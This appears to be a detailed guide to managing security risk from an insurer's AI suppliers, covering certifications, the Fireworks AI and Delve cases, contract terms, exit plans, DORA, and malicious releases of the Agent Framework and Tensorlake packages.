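| FedRAMP 20x | Cloud services for US federal agencies, largely through automated checks | FedRAMP, using evidence from the supplier and independent assessors | Automated checks repeat continually | Engineering work and assessors' fees |
| STAR for AI | Answers to the AI-CAIQ questionnaire; the higher level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The supplier, or a certification body at the higher level | Every year at the lower level | Staff time at the lower level |
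| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's safeguards and its behaviour under simulated attack | An independent auditor and testers | Every year, with tests every quarter | By quotation |

Cyber Essentials requires every certified firm to have five controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt updates. Under ISO 27001, the supplier assesses its own risks, chooses its controls accordingly, and lists them in a statement of applicability, which a buyer should request along with the certificate. Of 53 firms that DSIT surveyed with ISO 27001 but without Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. That is about 22 firms, and the answers were self-reported, so the true share could be much higher or lower. But the survey shows that ISO 27001, the more expensive certificate, doesn't guarantee all five controls.

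ISO 42001 has a similar weakness for AI. The auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, whether it assesses the effects of its AI on people, and whether it controls the quality of its data. She doesn't look for a backdoor in the model or try to trick it with a manipulated letter. The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, dates only from 2025, so a buyer should check whether the certifier's accreditation covers ISO 42001 or only the older ISO 27001.

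AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product itself. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, arranges insurance for AI agents, so it has reason to care whether the tests predict losses, but also reason to promote the certificate. The standard is too new for there to be a record of incidents at certified and uncertified firms. FedRAMP 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, gives agencies more recent evidence. Suppliers provide machine-readable results from automated checks, so an agency can see a changed setting sooner than it would in an annual report. Automation works well for checking settings such as encryption, but much less well for checking things such as whether staff follow the procedure when somebody leaves.

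### CMMC since November 2026

CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for contractors, was due to begin Phase 2, its move to outside certification, on 10 November 2026. In July, the Pentagon suspended Phases 2, 3 and 4, leaving Phase 1 in force, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments. The pause was still in effect at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

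The Department of War's *About CMMC* describes the remaining requirements. At Level 1, for ordinary contract information, a contractor assesses itself every year against 15 requirements and must meet all of them. At Level 2, for sensitive but unclassified information, a contractor assesses itself every three years against 110 NIST requirements and affirms its compliance every year. It has up to 180 days to close some gaps. The government still carries out selected assessments of its own.

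Cost was the main reason for the pause. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told the hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for the preparation, the outside assessor and any repairs. A contractor that met the requirements honestly would need some of those repairs even without an assessor. Lattie and other witnesses wanted the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies and systems would need the expensive protection, though Lattie did not ask for lower requirements.

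There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported in May that there were only around 100, while experts thought the scheme needed thousands. At one assessment a week each, they would complete about 5,000 a year, in a market of tens of thousands of contractors. Any new scheme for AI suppliers could face the same shortage, since few people can assess both security and machine learning.

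The Pentagon has not decided what comes next. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and less dependent on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to its consultation supported the pause. By late October a reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

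Large contractors can still demand outside certification from their subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23.3% of large contractors surveyed were relaxing their requirements, and 39.5% had not decided. Redspin, which ran the survey, assesses companies for CMMC, so it has an interest in showing continued demand.

### Certifying resilience

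Most of these schemes concentrate on keeping attackers out. Resilience is the ability to keep working during an attack or failure and to recover afterwards. Assessing it adds recovery tests, in which the supplier restores its service from backups and times the recovery. It can also include continuity exercises, in which staff work without a system they normally need, and attacks by hired testers on live systems while the defenders do their normal jobs.

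For an inference provider, a recovery test should cover the model as well as the customer data. If attackers replaced the model file last month, the backup may contain the altered file, so the test should compare the restored file's hash with the original's. The provider also needs GPUs to run the model, so a backup in another city is of little use if all the GPUs there are already busy.

Cyber Essentials does not require controls for backups or continuity. SOC 2 covers recovery if the supplier chose the "availability" category, and the accountants then examine records showing that the supplier tested its recovery plan. ISO 27001 auditors also examine plans and records. ISO 22301, the business continuity standard, requires a programme of exercises, and the auditor reviews their results. Under the last three schemes, the supplier performs the test and an outsider reviews the records. Those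 records are much better evidence than a questionnaire answer, because a supplier cannot easily explain away a record showing that it promised recovery in four hours and took eleven.

In threat-led penetration testing, outside testers copy the methods of real attackers on a firm's live systems. The EU's DORA law requires these tests at least every three years for financial firms that regulators select. A test can include the firm's technology suppliers, and several firms that share a supplier can test it together. The Bank of England runs a similar British programme, CBEST, which uses accredited testers. These tests are too expensive for a labelling firm of 20 people. If the regulator selects the insurer, though, a joint test with other insurers would be the best chance of seeing how the inference provider copes with a serious attack.

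### What the Cyber Essentials evidence supports

Cyber Essentials has better evidence behind it than most certificates, but the British government has claimed more for it than that evidence supports. NCSC reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, using data from the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that the minister responsible cited this figure at the scheme's tenth anniversary, in October 2024, and said "we can now prove that" the scheme works. An earlier NCSC figure, which DSIT cites, was 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data and a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate.

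Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in cover, but firms that seek a security certificate probably differ from those that don't. Certified firms could therefore make far fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose careful firms make claims at a rate of 0.2% a year and careless firms at 2%. If all certified firms are careful and only one in ten of the others is, the rate is 0.2% for certified firms and 1.82% for the others, a difference of 89%. The real gap between careful and careless firms may be smaller, and part of the 92% is probably a real effect, but we can't tell how much from the figure alone. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, and such a small group is unlikely to resemble the rest.

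In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues tested the five controls. They drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 made public in the two years before 2015. Through interviews and system reviews at four small firms, they found that 137 of the vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop each one. The controls fully mitigated 95 (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and did not mitigate the other 2.

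DSIT's evaluation cites this work as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of such vulnerabilities, a figure that seems to combine full and partial mitigation. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, mitigation depended on a software maker releasing a fix, and the firm remains exposed until it does. Such and colleagues also assumed that firms applied the controls almost perfectly, and they did not test the controls with attacks. They left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks, so the result is little evidence of protection against an attacker who tricks an employee of the labelling firm into giving up a password.

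DSIT's own evaluation relies on what firms reported. Its contractor surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one, and interviewed 33 of the holders. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But they thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate, and if so, the scheme added little. DSIT suspects overconfidence, partly because organisations that had never certified were about as sure of their own security. Among holders that used the scheme to manage suppliers, 8% noticed fewer incidents and 57% found the effect too hard to judge.

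NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw about 80% fewer incidents. The firms did not volunteer, which partly avoids the problem of self-selection by careful firms. However, there was no comparison group, and the wealth manager may have made other improvements at the same time.

The dissertation *Mind the security gap* points out that certified organisations, including prominent ones, still get hacked. A few such cases don't rule out a large benefit from certification. The evidence is good enough for the insurer to ask a small supplier for Cyber Essentials Plus, where an outsider tests the machines, but not to assume that the supplier's risk has fallen by 92%.

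### The accusations against Delve

All this assumes that the assessor really assessed the supplier. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and other certificates quickly, of faking much of the process. The writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company hosted public pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place. The American Bazaar quotes further allegations that Delve fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and used "certification mills" that approved them without checking.

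The writer, apparently working with other dissatisfied customers, relied partly on leaked reports. Development Corporate, a business blog, says the analysis found the same boilerplate in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve denied generating the reports and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain some of the similarity, because SOC 2 reports do share a lot of standard wording and any company that prepares them in bulk will reuse text. They would not explain invented board meetings or conclusions that existed before the auditor saw any evidence.

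TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reported a second round of accusations, supported by a video and Slack messages. These remain accusations by an anonymous author. Oliver wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that he had not verified them but found them specific enough to take seriously. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog by another compliance company, reported that some customers said they were moving to rivals and that Delve had left the start-up programme Y Combinator. Neither event proves that a particular report was false.

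LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications before attackers published malicious versions of its package. Nothing published about the two cases establishes that fake certificates let the attackers in. The attackers took over LiteLLM's release process, which even an honest SOC 2 audit might have excluded, since the supplier decides which systems the report covers. An insurer that relied on LiteLLM's certificates would have had two separate problems. The assessment may have been unsound, and it may not have covered the package the insurer installed.

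The insurer could have noticed some warning signs. For example, an audit that takes days can't have observed controls over several months. If several suppliers send reports, the insurer can compare the sections that ought to differ, such as the description of each supplier's systems. It can also call the accounting firm to ask who did the fieldwork and how the firm chose its samples.

The 2025 text of California's bill AB 1405 would create a public register in which AI auditors enrol with the state, and would let people report misconduct by them. The register would help buyers confirm that an auditor exists. But enrolment is much weaker than accreditation, because nobody watches the auditor work before listing it. Accounting firms already need a licence, so if the accusations against Delve are true, a register alone would not have prevented the misconduct.

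### Paperwork or fewer questionnaires

Critics say that certificates reward paperwork, because suppliers learn what the assessor wants to see, produce it once a year, and then go back to their usual habits. Oliver argues that the industry has turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". A supplier with $50,000 to spend on security may get more protection from two months of an engineer's time than from an audit.

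Without certification, most suppliers have to answer a separate questionnaire from every customer. If an inference provider has 400 business customers and each questionnaire takes half a day, answering them takes 200 working days a year, and the answers are only self-declarations. DSIT found that 48% of certificate holders saved time on checking a potential supplier that had Cyber Essentials, and 59% if it had the Plus version. Among holders that were suppliers themselves, 76% said certification reduced the checks that customers asked of them. These firms bought the certificate and may want to justify it, but the saving is plausible.

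The critics are right to object to certificates that a buyer files without reading, and to requiring an expensive one from every supplier regardless of what it can access. For the insurer's labelling firm, Cyber Essentials Plus can reasonably replace the short questionnaire. For the inference provider, a SOC 2 Type 2 report with the model servers in scope can replace most of the general questions, leaving the insurer time for those the accountants didn't ask, such as whether the provider trains on customers' letters. Certificates don't help with the gateway library, because volunteers maintain it and there is no company to certify.

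## Contract terms, access limits and exit plans

A supplier with good certificates can still be breached. The insurer therefore has to limit what each supplier can reach, agree what the supplier must do after an attack, and plan how to operate without it. The October 2026 attacks on Fireworks AI, an American inference provider, are a useful case because three of its customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) published accounts of what they lost.

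### How attackers got into Fireworks

Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 companies, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Fireworks also holds customers' datasets, partly trained models, and credentials that let customers' jobs reach other systems.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) sets out a timeline from the company's bulletins and its customers' notices. On 6 October, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials to read environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. Developers often keep keys there, and these variables included customers' keys and tokens. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets. On 9 November, it said the attackers had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set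 of accounts, datasets and incomplete models.

By then, attackers had also come in through one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud company that hosted its research machines and was therefore a sub-supplier to Fireworks' customers. The cloud company had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the attackers used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

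Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, which means running AI models with stolen credentials at the victim's expense, or selling that access. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this is the company's own claim. By mid-November Fireworks had not said how the attackers first got its credentials. All three customers trace their losses to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all.

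### Uber's licence images and silent alerts

Uber had set up a separate cloud storage environment for Fireworks' work. On 7 October attackers used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driver's licences from it, along with text extracted from the images, such as names, addresses and licence numbers. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026) gives the total as 149,346. Early news reports had counted 7,870 people in three states.

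Uber had alerts switched on, but none went off. In an Iowa filing quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber explained that the attackers used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". An alert for unfamiliar users will miss an attacker who uses the supplier's own credentials. An alert on volume might have worked, because 149,346 licences in a day would have stood out if Fireworks normally read 1,000. But if Fireworks regularly processed licences in bulk, the theft could have looked like ordinary work.

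The separate environment limited the damage, because the stolen credentials opened none of Uber's other systems. Keeping less data in it would have limited the damage further. If the licences had built up evenly over a year and Uber had deleted each one after a week, the attackers would have found about 2,900 of them. Restricting the credentials to Fireworks' network addresses might not have helped, because Uber's wording suggests that the requests may have come through Fireworks' own systems.

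### Cursor's old session traces

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket, an online folder through which the two companies shared data. The key could only read files, which stopped the attackers from altering anything there, but reading was enough. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how the attack continued:

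1. The attackers copied traces of coding sessions, which are records of what users and the coding agent did. Most dated from 2025, and some contained credentials that nobody had removed.
2. These credentials let the attackers into online services that Cursor uses for its own work. There they found old source code, support data and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
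3. On 29 October they used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users.

The credentials exposed in the traces affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, but they were enough to start the attack. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. The attackers already had the credential that could publish extensions, however, and they used a tampered extension to try to gain remote access to users' machines. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor believes a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

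Removing secrets from the traces before storing them would have stopped the chain of events at its start. A narrower key would also have helped, for example one that opened only the files Fireworks needed that week.

### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes note and document software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models in its product. It also used Fireworks to classify users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that the attackers took transcripts of these chats, including users' messages and the model's answers, and that about 1% of users were affected. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup* gives Notion's figure as fewer than 1% of workspaces. The two figures measure different things, since a workspace can have many users.

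A supplier has to see a chat to classify it, but doesn't need to keep it afterwards. Notion might not have needed to send every chat either. If 20% of a customer's chats are about programming, a random sample of 2,000 would usually estimate that share to within two percentage points. The drawback of sending fewer chats is that a customer with only 50 in the sample would get a much rougher estimate.

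### The cost of each limit

| Limit | What it reduces | What it doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less data, deleted sooner | The size of any theft | Theft of the data in use that day | The customer has to build and check the deletion, and send the data again to repeat old work |
| Narrower keys | What one stolen key opens | Misuse of whatever the key still opens | More keys to manage, and jobs that fail when a permission is missing |
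| Network restrictions | Use of a stolen key from the attacker's own machines | An attacker inside the supplier's systems | Access breaks when the supplier changes its addresses |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key days later | An attacker who can still request new ones | A service that issues them, which can itself fail |
| Secrets removed from logs | Further break-ins with credentials found in logs | Unusual secrets, such as a password in the middle of a sentence | Filters also delete harmless text, which makes faults harder to trace |

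Deleting data sooner is the best starting point for the insurer, because it works however the attackers get in. The inference provider needs each letter for only a few seconds to produce a draft. The insurer can ask for a setting that stores nothing, and it can replace names and policy numbers with codes before sending each letter. The codes take some work, since a letter may mention the customer's name in several places and the insurer has to restore the right name in the draft.

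Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents between October and early November. Wiz traced stolen keys from two of the affected companies. In both cases, the thieves tested the key within 30 minutes. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, and after seven days in the other. A short-lived key that expired after an hour would have worked for the test but not for the heavy use. The delay between theft and use can be much longer. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes criminal groups using credentials that others had stolen months earlier.

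The key in the seven-day case already had restrictions, but one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Limiting what a key can do doesn't limit how often someone can use it, so the insurer also needs a spending cap. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, recommends a separate key for each project and a cap set at the model provider. But a cap set too low would stop the assistant after a storm, when the insurer may receive ten times as many letters as usual.

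### Access that the company never approved

In April 2026, attackers broke into Vercel, which hosts web applications, through a tool the company had never assessed. According to iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation*, Vercel blamed a small third-party AI tool from a start-up called Context.ai, which connected to Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for companies. A Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and given the tool broad access to it. Attackers who had broken into Context.ai used this access to take over the account, then moved into Vercel's internal systems, where they could read customers' environment variables that had not been marked as sensitive.

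No contract term would have helped, since Vercel had no agreement with Context.ai. An administrator can prevent this kind of access by setting Google Workspace to block outside applications until somebody approves them. She should also review the access employees have already granted. Requiring approval causes delays, and if it takes a month, some employees will copy their work into a personal account, where the company can't see it. An insurer that adopts this rule should therefore answer most requests within a day or two.

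Mixpanel, by contrast, was an approved supplier that held little sensitive data. It analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. After attackers exported some of Mixpanel's data in November 2025, OpenAI said that no chats, passwords, keys or payment details had leaked. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for 'swift move' in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reports that the data did include developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. Criminals can use these details to write convincing fraudulent emails. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

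The loss was small because OpenAI had sent Mixpanel little, and OpenAI could probably have sent less. Counting page visits doesn't require names or email addresses. OpenAI could send a random number for each user instead and keep the list that matches numbers to people. Analysts would then need an extra step to contact a user.

### Contract terms and their reasons

The insurer should insist on the following terms with suppliers that rank high enough for a full assessment. The deadlines are suggestions.

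| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Notice within 24 hours of suspecting unauthorised access, with updates as the facts change | The insurer can revoke a key before anybody uses it |
| Audit rights | Access to records and systems, yearly and after an incident | A supplier that promises deletion may not carry it out |
| Sub-supplier approval | A full list, including hosts of test and development machines, and 30 days to object to a change | Attackers can reach the insurer's data through companies it has never heard of |
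| Notice of model changes | 60 days' notice, with the old version available meanwhile | The insurer needs time to rerun its tests |
| Deletion | Deletion on a schedule and at the end, including copies and backups, with written confirmation | Attackers can't steal data that the supplier no longer has |
| Cooperation in an investigation | Access logs kept for a year and handed over on request | The insurer has to work out whose data leaked |

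If the notification deadline runs from the day the supplier confirms that customer data leaked, the supplier can investigate for weeks before the clock starts. The attackers took Uber's data the day after Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials, and Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. Notice within 24 hours of that discovery might have reached Uber just before the theft or just after it. Notion learned only on 2 November, nine days after the attack through the cloud company. Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a supplier may object that they alarm customers for nothing. But replacing a key usually takes an administrator less than an hour, so the insurer can tolerate several false alarms for each real one.

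The sub-supplier list also needs careful wording, because suppliers often list only the companies that help deliver the service. Such a list could leave out a company that hosts research machines, which is where the attackers got in on 24 October.

If the insurer is in the EU, data protection law already provides some of these terms. A company that processes personal data for another must report a breach "without undue delay", get permission for sub-suppliers, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. But the law sets no number of hours for that report, and it doesn't cover model changes or a stolen key that exposes no personal data. The insurer has to negotiate those points.

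A large provider may refuse to change its standard contract for a small customer. Compensation is often capped, commonly at the fees paid over the past year. If the insurer pays €60,000 a year and a breach forces it to write to 100,000 customers at €2 each, it would spend €200,000 and recover at most €60,000 under such a cap. A customer that can't get better terms can still decide what data to send, so access limits matter most when the contract offers the least protection.

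### Planning the exit

An exit plan has to cover both an emergency, when the insurer cuts off a supplier within hours, and an orderly move over several months. The Fireworks customers had to make an emergency exit. Uber cut its data connections as soon as it heard of the breach. Notion disconnected the day after Fireworks notified it, but had to switch off Insights. Cursor moved its model traffic to other providers. Switching was easier because the models were open-weight, so other inference providers could run them. If a model were available only from its maker, the insurer would have to change the model as well.

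For the claims assistant, a plan could have five steps:

1. **Choose replacements.** For the language model, the insurer names another provider of the same model, if there is one, and a different model in case the original becomes unavailable everywhere.
2. **Keep prompts and data at home.** A prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. The insurer stores its prompts, test claims and training examples on its own machines in ordinary file formats. A fine-tuned version of a hosted model usually can't move to another company, but the examples used to make it can.
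3. **Adapt the prompts.** Instructions refined over months for one model may work badly with another, so the insurer keeps a tested version for each.
4. **Test the replacement.** The insurer runs the same old claims through both models after every update and compares the drafts.
5. **Rehearse the switch.** Once or twice a year, the assistant runs on the replacement for a day. The plan also states who can order a real switch at night or at a weekend.

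The test in step 4 needs several hundred claims. If the replacement makes a serious mistake in 2% of letters, a test with 100 letters has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of showing none. With 500 letters, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

A standby provider is one more company that could leak the insurer's data. Invented letters avoid this risk during testing, but they tend to be tidier than real ones and make the replacement look better than it is. A few hundred real letters with the names removed are a reasonable compromise.

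### When a supplier withdraws or a government excludes it

A supplier can withdraw for reasons that a security assessment doesn't cover, as Cursor found when OpenAI gave it 76 days' notice. The insurer should compare the notice period in each contract with the time a replacement would take. If rebuilding the assistant around another agent framework takes five months, a two-month notice period is too short. A supplier can also close altogether. In autumn 2026, the hosting platform Zeabur announced that it would close because of its own security incident, Infobae reports.

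Governments can also exclude a supplier. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the department six months to phase them out. In March the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label, which Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, keeps a company's products out of defence contracts.

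The government argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that a company that objected to some uses might alter or disable its model during a war. Anthropic argued that the label punished it for speaking publicly, that the law wasn't meant for a contract dispute with an American company, and that it couldn't interfere with a model running on the military's classified networks.

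Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one version of the label and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version, because it considered financial harm to one company less serious than interfering with military procurement during a conflict. Neither interim ruling settled whether the label was lawful. A contractor should check the latest orders in both cases before it uses or drops Claude.

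The government's concern about a model that its maker can change or switch off is reasonable, and it applies to almost any hosted model. But the ordinary remedy is to use another supplier, and Lin remarked that the department could simply have stopped using Claude. Whoever was right, a contractor that had built its defence work around one model had to be ready to replace it within months, on a deadline set by a dispute it had no part in.

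### DORA, the fullest legal model

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes contract terms, exit plans and a list of suppliers compulsory, and puts the largest technology suppliers under direct supervision.

Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor. For each service, the register lists the supplier, the business function that depends on the service, and where the supplier stores the data. For critical or important functions, it also records the sub-suppliers that matter to the service, how hard the supplier is to replace, when the firm last audited the supplier, and whether an exit plan exists. The insurer's own inventory already contains much of this information. The insurer has to decide whether claims handling is a critical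 or important function. It almost certainly is, though the insurer could argue that the assistant isn't essential to claims handling if staff can easily manage without it.

DORA requires certain terms in every technology contract, including terms on data locations, help during an incident, and the return of data if the supplier fails. For critical functions, it adds audit rights, reporting duties and a transition period in which the supplier must keep providing the service. The transition period would protect the insurer if the supplier suddenly withdrew, unlike the EU's rules on switching cloud providers. The firm must also document its exit plans and test them sufficiently.

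Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers on which many financial firms depend. European authorities can designate these suppliers as critical, then request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can be charged up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day, for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. None had AI models as its main business, so a firm such as Fireworks would be supervised only indirectly, through its financial customers.

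Critics object to the paperwork, and a register that a firm updates once a year will be out of date if an AI supplier changes its model twice in that time. Exit plans can also become a formality if the firm tests them only on paper. Still, the registers let a supervisor see that 50 insurers rely on the same cloud company, which no single insurer could find out.

DORA's contract rules don't apply to the volunteers who maintain the gateway library, but the detailed rules under DORA require firms to track the open-source libraries that support their critical functions, including versions and updates.

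## Choosing and installing software packages and agent tools

A contract with a supplier can't stop an attacker from publishing a malicious release in the supplier's name. The team that installs packages therefore needs its own rules on which releases it accepts, how soon after publication it installs them, and on which machines.

### What one install command does

When a developer types `pip install agent-framework`, the installer also adds all of that package's direct and indirect dependencies. For the insurer's agent framework, one command installs 141 packages, and the insurer chose only one of them. Most packages accept a range of versions for each dependency, such as "version 1.26 or newer", and the installer normally takes the newest release in that range. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next.

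Attackers can also add their own dependencies to legitimate packages. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* describes an extra dependency in these versions that ran a script during installation. Developers who had asked only for TanStack got the extra package too.

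Code in a package can run at three moments:

- **During installation.** An npm package can include scripts that the installer runs, and some Python packages run code while the installer builds them. A developer can switch this off with npm's `--ignore-scripts` option, or with pip's `--only-binary :all:`, which accepts only ready-built packages. A few legitimate packages need their scripts and stop working without them.
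- **Whenever Python starts.** Python reads files ending in `.pth` from its package folder at every start. They exist to tell Python where to look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with `import`.
- **When a program imports the package.** In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) found five malicious versions of npm packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. The code in them ran at import, so switching off installation scripts would not have stopped it.

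### The Agent Framework releases of 17 November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, the same kind of component as the insurer's framework. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November, someone published version 1.26.1 on PyPI under Microsoft's name. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) explains that this release added a `.pth` file, so its code ran every time Python started, even if no program used the framework. The framework kept working because the release still depended on Microsoft's genuine core package.

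The added code collected credentials from environment variables, files and up to 300 other running programs. It mainly targeted credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but also those for GitHub, Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Hugging Face. It also requested new identity tokens from Azure, which are short-lived credentials that a cloud provider issues to a machine or build job in place of a password. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder says in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". Some requests would have failed, and the security company JFrog found that one was malformed, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*.

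PyPI quarantined the first release after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker published version 1.26.2, which PyPI removed about eight minutes after that, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Other accounts of the removal time differ slightly. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts it at roughly 21:20, and Read found both releases gone by 21:30. The second release had the same purpose but different file names, so a search for the first release's file names would have missed it. A developer who heard that 1.26.1 was malicious and upgraded to 1.26.2 would have installed the stealer again.

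Help Net Security reports that three companies that look for malicious packages (StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket) caught the releases. A program could have checked for the warning signs. Microsoft normally publishes a ready-built file and a source file for each version, plus a core package with the same version number. Version 1.26.1 had only the ready-built file and no matching core package, and Read found no such release in Microsoft's source repository. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) also flags a maintainer account created the same day.

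The number of victims is uncertain. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads, based on an average of 287 an hour. That matches the first release alone, and adding the eight minutes of the second gives nearly 190. Both figures assume a steady rate through the day, and some downloads go to mirrors and scanners that never run the code. Read found that the address collecting the stolen data had received at most 50 submissions, though a single submission could contain working credentials for a whole company.

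Nobody outside Microsoft has established how the attacker got publishing rights. Microsoft temporarily closed the source repository, and Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, apologised for the disruption and called the closure a necessary precaution. The repository reopened on 30 November, and Microsoft said the malicious code had been in the published packages, not the repository, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?*.

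### The Tensorlake release of 8 October 2026

Tensorlake sells isolated environments where AI agents and the code they write can run without touching the customer's own machines. Developers use the service through a kit they install from npm. On 8 October, attackers compromised version 0.5.144 of the kit, as Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports.

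The malicious code ran during installation, on developers' computers and build servers, where Tensorlake's isolation doesn't apply. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the code looked for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the configuration files of AI development tools. If it found credentials for publishing packages, it tried to spread automatically by publishing malicious versions of the victim's packages.

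Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. npm removed it, and a clean version soon followed. The kit has around 12,000 downloads a week, so at the average rate the release would have been downloaded about 13 times before it was detected.

### The odds of installing a short-lived release

Many teams run a daily build, which assembles a program from its source code and packages. Suppose the insurer's daily build starts at a random time and always installs the newest version of the agent framework. A malicious release is public for 31 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the chance that the build installs it is 31/1,440, or about 2%.

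A company with 50 such builds, each starting at its own random time, has about a 66% chance of at least one infection. If all 50 start at the same moment, the chance is only 2%, the same as for a single build, but all 50 would get the malicious release together. Real builds fall somewhere between these cases, because many start when a developer changes the code. The Agent Framework attack began in the early afternoon in California, when many developers were at work.

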